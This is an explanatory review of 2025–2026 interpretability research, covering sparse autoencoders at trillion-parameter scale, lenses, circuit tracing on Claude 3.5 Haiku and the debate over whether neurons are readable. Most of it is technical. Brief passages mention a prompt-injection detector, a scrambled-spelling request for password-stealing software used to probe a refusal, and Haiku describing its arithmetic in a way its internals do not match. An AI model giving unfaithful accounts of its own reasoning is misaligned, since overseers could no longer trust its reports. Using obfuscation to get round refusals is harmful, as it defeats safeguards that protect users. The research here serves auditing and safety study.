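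Turning some features up too far also made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire suspects that the model detects its own confusion and corrects for it. If so, suppressing dishonesty in a reasoning model by steering may be harder than it looks. Goodfire released the autoencoders publicly but says they do not solve the overall problem of understanding a model's mechanisms.

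### Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire then tried a model with a trillion parameters, Kimi K2 Thinking. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is mostly about engineering, because the first obstacle was collecting enough activations. Training a useful autoencoder for a small model might take tens of millions of tokens. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens, which it compares to about half of English Wikipedia. It recorded only one layer and compressed the data, but the activations still took up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. If each of Kimi K3's 93 layers needed the same space, recording all of them would take about 3,000 terabytes.

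The main saving came from having the model read existing text instead of generating it one token at a time. The model can process many tokens of existing text at once, and the activations are just as useful for training. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models. SGLang gains speed by packing unrelated texts together and cutting long ones into pieces, so the new code had to track which token each activation belonged to. It also copied the activations to a separate place in the chips' memory so that disk access never delayed the model.

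The result was 14,000 tokens a second on one node, a machine with eight graphics chips.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Time for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A naive approach | 100 | 347 days |
| One node | 14,000 | 60 hours |
| Ten nodes | 140,000 | 6 hours |

(Goodfire rounds the first figure up to "over a year".) The mixture-of-experts design was only a minor obstacle, because Goodfire recorded the list after the experts had added their outputs to it, and the list has the same length whichever experts the router picks. However, this means the features do not show which experts produced them.

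Goodfire trained an autoencoder on this data, displayed some of the features it found, and used them to steer the model. Goodfire could change Kimi's reasoning by turning features up or down while the model was writing its chain of thought. This is good evidence that the method runs on a trillion-parameter model and finds at least some features that affect what the model writes.

It is much weaker evidence about how well the features describe the model. Goodfire's account does not give the number of features, the share that were dead, the accuracy of the reconstruction and labels, or the success rate of the steering. It also does not include a coverage check like the one Templeton and colleagues ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. That model could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them.

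Rare concepts are likely to be hard to find in Kimi too. Templeton and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder needs around a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Such a concept would appear about three times in Goodfire's 3 billion tokens.

A complete dictionary would also produce more results than a person could easily read. With up to 300 active features per token, a 500-token answer has as many as 150,000 feature activations in one layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many features as "boring", concerned with syntax or particular words. It reports an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, in which the researchers averaged the activations over a whole message and trained an autoencoder on the averages.

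In one test, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary autoencoder mainly found features for numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged one found a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model chose the averaged features as the better description of the message 77 percent of the time. But averaging loses detail, since the judging model picked the right message from ten candidates only 74 percent of the time with averaged features, compared with 95 percent with ordinary ones. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

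### Reading predictions halfway through

A lens is a way to look inside a model that takes less compute. It turns the activations at an intermediate point into probabilities for the next token, as if that point were the end of the model. The simplest kind applies the model's own final step to these activations, but this often gives a poor result because earlier layers may store information differently. Researchers therefore train a translator for each point they want to read. They train it to match the model's own final prediction, so nobody has to label any data.

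These translators get very large. Llama-3.3-70B uses lists of 8,192 numbers, so a full translator is a grid of 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67 million parameters. In August 2026, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, introduced OmniLens, which replaces the grid with

$$I + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The grid $I$ leaves the list unchanged, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and $A$ and $B$ are two narrow grids whose shorter side is $r$. With $r = 64$, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 1 million parameters. This reduces the total for 482 lenses from about 32 billion parameters, nearly half the size of the model, to about half a billion. A second change is to compare the lens with the model on a selection of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which saves memory during training.

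Pettyjohn and colleagues trained all 482 lenses on Llama-3.3-70B. They also ran eight training steps on Llama-3.1-405B, using 96 GPUs. This showed that the software works at that size, but eight steps are too few to produce usable lenses. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they used the lenses to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in a text. The detector scored 0.80 on one set of science questions, compared with 0.68 using the simplest kind of lens. Guessing would score 0.5.

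The lenses also gave a clear example of how information can be present in a model without being used. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers looked for components whose readings contained toxic words, then edited those components to make the model's output less toxic. Editing the outputs of the feed-forward stages reduced toxicity most, although they showed the fewest signs of it. Editing the inputs to those stages, which showed strong signs of toxicity, increased it.

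A trained lens is fitted to the model's final answer, so it may learn to predict that answer without showing what the activations represent at that point in the computation. It also outputs only tokens, so it may miss a concept that has no obvious word.

### Are the features really there?

A more basic doubt is whether the directions that sparse autoencoders find belong to the model or are an artefact of the method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features between runs. If the model had one true list of concepts and the method found it, the runs should have agreed. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations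 rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of them, but few features were near that figure. Many had a match in almost every run, and a smaller group had one in almost none.

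The unstable features also mattered less. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being active less often, still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The labels of unstable features tended to describe fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often stood for phrases and meanings.

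Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, but each run divided the region differently. Similarly, two people can correctly describe positions on the same tabletop using axes that point in different directions. This makes the disagreement between runs less worrying, but a label on one of these features may describe how the autoencoder divided the region rather than a unit in the model.

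*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised a harder objection by checking, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whether autoencoders that were prevented from learning properly would still pass the usual tests. In the most successful version, every decoder direction was initialized randomly and had to stay close to its initial value.

| Test | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
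|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a label when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about what language Parisians speak remains French. This kind of editing resembles steering, so the result also weakens steering as evidence. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

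"Near random" is a looser restriction than it sounds. Each direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 can then have a learned part of length 0.6, which is very large in a space where random directions hardly overlap. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Learning therefore contributes something, but the standard tests measure its contribution poorly.

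Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK design found 43 percent. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations as well as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet can therefore still miss most of the features.

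They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method, which seems fair. Their work doesn't refute the findings about the code-error feature, which rest on specific predictions that proved correct. But it does show that a high average score is weak evidence that the rest of a dictionary is any good. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders on practical tasks support this conclusion.

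The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations is also incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on a measure that other researchers had used, but that measure compares the damage with the effect of setting all the activations to zero, which harms the predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

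Larger dictionaries reduce the remainder, some of which may be unstructured noise. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, so an autoencoder that leaves this much out of GPT-4 would leave out even more of a bigger model unless the autoencoder grew too.

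## Can one answer be traced through the model's internal steps?

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find how a model's active features led to one another on a single prompt, which even a perfect list of those features would not show. They look for a circuit, a set of internal parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, running from the words of the prompt to the token the model produced. Because the circuit describes the mechanism behind one particular output, interpreting the model and explaining its decision are almost the same task here.

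In March 2025, Anthropic published the best-known version of this kind of tracing in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published.

### Building an attribution graph

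The method starts with a stand-in for the model, called a replacement model. It keeps the attention stages but replaces the neurons of the feed-forward stages with features that people can label. These come from a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to predict what a feed-forward stage will output from what goes into it. Its features therefore take over part of the computation. Each feature reads a token's list of numbers at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

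$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output at layer $\ell$, $a^k$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions those features add at layer $\ell$.

Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

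That would be a poor basis for an explanation, so the researchers correct the replacement for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and token, and add it back as an "error node". They also fix the attention scores (attention patterns) and the factors that the model uses to rescale its lists at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

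Fixing these values also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it feeds the target on this prompt. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 2.5, of which 60 percent comes from "Texas" and 8 percent from a source that nobody can interpret.

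An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, connecting the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program adds up each node's influence on the output along all paths and discards the nodes with the least influence. With the usual settings, it removes about 90 percent of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

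All of this describes the replacement. To check it against the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before running these experiments. However, the technique holds some activations fixed during the change, so certain predicted effects on other features are bound to appear. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

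### Dallas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital, or have memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contains both routes. In the first, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, the word "capital" feeds a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, and both feed a group that promotes "Austin". The second is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

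When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku wrote something that was not a capital.

The best test was to replace the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced California's capital, so the model must have used its representation of the state to reach the answer. Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, though the researchers had to apply some of them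 more strongly.

Most people would have guessed that the model gave its answer because Dallas is in Texas and the question asked for a capital. That explanation was already plausible, and the swap is good evidence that it is also faithful.

### Adding 36 and 59

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Haiku replies that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph of its internal steps contains no such procedure.

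The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the final digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a single feature can't detect all the pairs that add up to 5, for example, without also detecting others. A feature's input is a sum of separate parts, say $g(a) + h(b)$ for the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the feature is active when that sum is positive. If it were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then $g(1) + h(4)$ and $g(2) + h(3)$ would both be positive. The same four terms can be regrouped as $g(1)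 + h(3)$ and $g(2) + h(4)$, so at least one of these would be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. So the model has to use narrower features first and combine them afterwards.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku confidently answered 98, where the tens digit is right and the 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments are stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any precise account of how the paths combine.

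The table entry was also active in text that is not obviously about addition, such as an academic citation, just before the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. To predict that year, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 correctly describes the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

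### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the tools for open-weight models, likewise says the graphs only partly reveal the steps.

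Error nodes account for some of the failures. In one test, researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. A safety auditor would particularly want to understand how a model handles prompts like this one.

Fixed attention patterns are another cause. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces its answer, "B", back to a feature active on the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain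 these patterns. The OpenMOSS group has also built readable replacements for the attention stages, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, offers the group's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

The replacement may also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore describe single steps more accurately than long chains of steps.

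Features with similar labels can have different effects. Researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features whose descriptions both pointed to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature fed into features for the numerical codes for colours on web pages, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

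The same researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 sets of similar features and asked it to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 using only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the tokens and later features that each one promoted improved the score to 0.355. A feature's connections help somewhat to show what it does, but even with them the model often ranked the wrong feature first.

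Finally, the work is slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and each graph explains one token. Understanding the graphs for a 500-token answer would therefore take 500 to 1,000 hours. Computing the graphs also takes time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100 chip for a simple question about an image. In practice, researchers choose the tokens that matter most. For example, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to check whether the reasoning is faithful.

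### More than one circuit can fit

Even if somebody overcame all of these problems and found a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly, it might not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found several circuits in the same network that each reproduced its behaviour without error.

Some models contain duplicate clusters of components. If one researcher disables the first cluster and another disables its duplicate, they will find different working circuits.

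Méloux and colleagues also found that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. For example, a neuron might be strongly active only when both of its inputs are. It computes "and" if strong activity means "true", but "or" if strong activity means "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

This is a serious objection to calling any one graph *the* explanation, but a weaker objection to narrower claims. Whatever other circuits Haiku contains, replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento, and any rival account would have to explain that too. One of several working circuits may be enough for a developer who wants to predict the effect of a change, but it is not enough for an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden motive, because the motive could be in a circuit that nobody traced.

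### Tracing neurons instead of features

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the transcoder's mistakes create the error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues showed that researchers can often trace the model's own neurons without a transcoder.

Most researchers had expected superposition to make neuron circuits too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were wrong to measure the output of the whole feed-forward stage. Using the activations of the neurons inside it made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which requires less computation.

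Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B would choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept a circuit intact, set everything outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the right verb's logit minus the wrong verb's. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. If $m$ is 5 for $M$, 4.6 for $C$ and 1 for $\varnothing$, the score is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test averages out the circuit and keeps the rest, which should destroy the behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

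For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the same model. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku. The match is impressive given the different model and method, but the researchers already knew which groups to expect, and this may have influenced their selection. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

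Some of the neurons still have meanings that don't fit their roles neatly. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one that promotes "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un".

### Automating the reading

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then automated the grouping and labelling. Their system groups neurons by which prompt words activate them and which output tokens they promote, though people still choose how many groups to make. Language models write labels for each group and score each label by how well it predicts the group's behaviour. The system traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics chips.

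A test on harmful medical advice is closer to a decision somebody might want to dispute. The prompt comes from a hurried user who complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and cannot remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all five at once. A language model judged 28 percent of its replies harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised that share to 88 percent, so these neurons seem to have made the replies safer. Doubling the activations of a group that responded to "ridiculous" raised the share to 90 percent. Removing words from the prompt might also have shown that "ridiculous" mattered, but not which neurons the word acted through.

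In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a description of each feature in a graph and asked it to group the features. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97, for about five cents per question. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to recover the structure that people had already found. Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. Another model selected ten of the resulting graphs for people to review, and two proved interesting.

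Automation has removed much of the labour of studying questions that researchers already understood. It is less clear how reliable the labels are when nobody knows the answer in advance.

| Work | Parts traced | Grouping done by | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Learned features | People | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) |
| Arora and colleagues, January 2026 | Neurons | People | Gemma 2 9B |
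| ADAG | Neurons | Software and language models | Qwen3 32B |
| Patel and colleagues | Mainly learned features | Language model | Gemma-2-2B |

### No trace at a trillion parameters

Nobody appears to have published a circuit trace for a model known to have a trillion parameters. The largest model of known size in the table, Qwen3 32B, has about one thirtieth as many.

Anthropic's original method would take a great deal of computing power at that scale. In a model shaped like Kimi K3, with 93 layers and lists of 7,168 numbers, each cross-layer feature would need one list for reading and an average of 47 for writing. A transcoder with 30 million features, as many as Haiku's, would have about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3. The transcoder would probably need even more features, since larger models tend to need larger dictionaries.

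Tracing neurons looks more promising because it needs no second network. Arora and colleagues point out that a mixture of experts keeps most of its neurons idle, which should help keep the circuits small. But if researchers held the router's choices fixed, as they do with attention patterns, the graph would show what the selected experts did with a token, not why the router selected them.

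## How much of a very large model is understood?

Tracing a model's neurons is worth the effort only if people can work out what the neurons do. If they can, researchers could study a model like Kimi K3 directly, without training a transcoder that might be larger than the model itself. For years, most researchers in the field thought people couldn't understand what neurons do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rested on a mistake, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. One critic estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

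### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata helped create the pessimism. In 2019, while studying the image-recognition network InceptionV1, he and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car among neurons where it would not interfere, so that later neurons could retrieve it. This became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves the car from that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

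Another famous neuron in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape found in both.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of those neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for every kind of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, some neurons in a network that is short of them should instead respond both to cars and to something unrelated. The experiment counts against superposition in this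 family of image networks, but language models have to cover far more subjects.

Cammarata's explanation for messy neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

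Earlier studies found few interpretable neurons in language models. In 2023, Anthropic had a rater try to interpret the neurons of a one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", give much higher figures. About 90 percent of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are still unexplained.

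These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which a strict auditor might count as separate jobs. An automated tool also reported several "unrelated" jobs for this neuron, but it had looked only at the text before the next word, which in many of those passages was "boat". Cammarata included an overall score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. He calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

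According to an essay summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that the model already had. If this is right, some of the effort that went into them was unnecessary.

### Tests on a 35-billion-parameter model

Goodfire followed the essay on 10 November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

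For every token, the router in each layer selects experts with a total of 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues began by keeping only the 320 strongest activations in each layer and setting the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. Neurons therefore seem to affect the output mostly when they are strongly active, and strong activations are also the easiest to describe.

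AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also had the model write passages to activate a neuron, and these activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A badly wrong description probably could not have helped with that.

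In the most demanding test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had generated from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible substitute could recover 0.008 of that, the generated activations would recover about 0.006.

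Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have one type of use, or one that matters far more than the rest. Others have a mixture of uses, and one neuron for Colorado also has a rare use connected with tornadoes.

### How demanding were the tests?

A rise of 2.9 percent in the average loss could hide serious damage on a few tokens. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the average loss was 2, the rise is 0.058. The loss might rise by 0.058 on every token, which would hardly matter, or by zero on 99 tokens and 5.8 on the hundredth. In the second case, the model would give the correct hundredth token about 1/330 of its former probability, which would matter a great deal to an auditor looking for rare bad behaviour.

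Lucius Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. The same rise is also more serious in a good model than in a poor one, since going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq prefers to express the damage as lost training compute, the measure that made the GPT-4 autoencoder look much worse.

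The 92.2 percent figure also leaves out some neurons. In the model that Goodfire tested, every token passes through a shared expert as well as the ones the router picks, and the researchers left the shared expert alone. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the shared expert's neurons too and found that the model had kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8 percent that Goodfire's figure implies. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, and a small minority of them, 12 percent, was then enough to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

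Testing against random text makes the 95 percent figure easier to reach. Hardly any random passages mention ships, so a judge given the description "ships" would do well on the Titanic neuron, even though the description is much too broad. A better test would require the judge to distinguish passages about the Titanic from passages about other shipwrecks.

Tests that are too easy to pass are a particular danger in this field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. Probes, attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments have likewise produced plausible explanations of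 networks with random parameters. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against a specific alternative explanation. Tigges and colleagues made this kind of check in one part of their study, where they compared neurons with random directions.

The choice of ordinary text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, on malicious prompts, and on patterns that a model could only have learned from the prompt itself. The author also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. This standard is hard to meet because the prompt alone can make the answer easy to predict. Most people who read the question about the state containing Dallas would predict "Austin" without examining the model's neurons.

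### The missing Kimi K3 results

Cammarata writes that dense models and mixtures of experts look roughly similar, and that Goodfire found similar results in models as large as K3. He left the details to the companion paper, but its findings are about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and K3 has 80 times as many parameters. As inneratom-ai notes, all the paper's sparsity figures come from that one Qwen model. As of early December 2026, Goodfire does not appear to have published its K3 results.

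The claim about trillion-parameter models is therefore an informed report from people who have examined such models, but it includes no numbers that others can check. Goodfire has the experience to make it credible, having already collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Another group with enough computing power could repeat the audit, since K3's weights are public.

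### Critics and independent support

The essay appeared on 15 October and drew objections within days. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top-tier models work inside, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall state of interpretability, as *Media Monitor* also reports. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

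Cammarata accepts that some readers have overstated the essay's claims. He says that readable neurons are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts made his remark three weeks before the companion study came out. Several experiments now support the claim about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it is no longer fair to call it "a hunch", but the term still describes the claim about K3 fairly well.

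Some support has also come from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the output, whereas most earlier work had looked at the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on a prompt about password cracking, for the tool John the Ripper, and on another about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the prompts that activate it, the neuron seems to do two unrelated jobs, and its automated description does not mention John.

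Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for things related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

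Superposition may also occur in the list of numbers that passes between a model's layers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress concepts in that list, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. A typical layer of K3 has more than 2.7 million neurons, counting all of its experts, but their inputs and outputs all pass through a list of 7,168 numbers. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking were trained on the equivalent lists in those models, so they could still be useful even if the neurons had no superposition.

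### Why 90 percent and 0.01 percent can both be right

The figures in this dispute are shares of different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job | How the neurons work together |
| 92.2% | Weak activations in the chosen experts that researchers can remove for 2.9% more loss | Whether rare behaviour depends on them |
| 95% | Correct judgements of whether a neuron fires, against random text | Whether a description is too broad |
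| 73% | Repairable damage that a simulated neuron repairs | What happens when many neurons are simulated together |
| About 1% or fewer | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | Whether its meaning changes between prompts |
| Under 0.01% | The inner workings of top-tier models that researchers understand | What would count as understanding them |

Cammarata's 90 percent is an estimate, based on a sample, of how many neurons a person could make sense of. It doesn't mean anybody has made sense of that many. K3 has roughly 250 million neurons, so researchers would have to study 25,000 closely to reach even 0.01 percent. Hilton's figure also seems to concern how a model produces its behaviour, and explaining that takes more than knowing what each neuron does.

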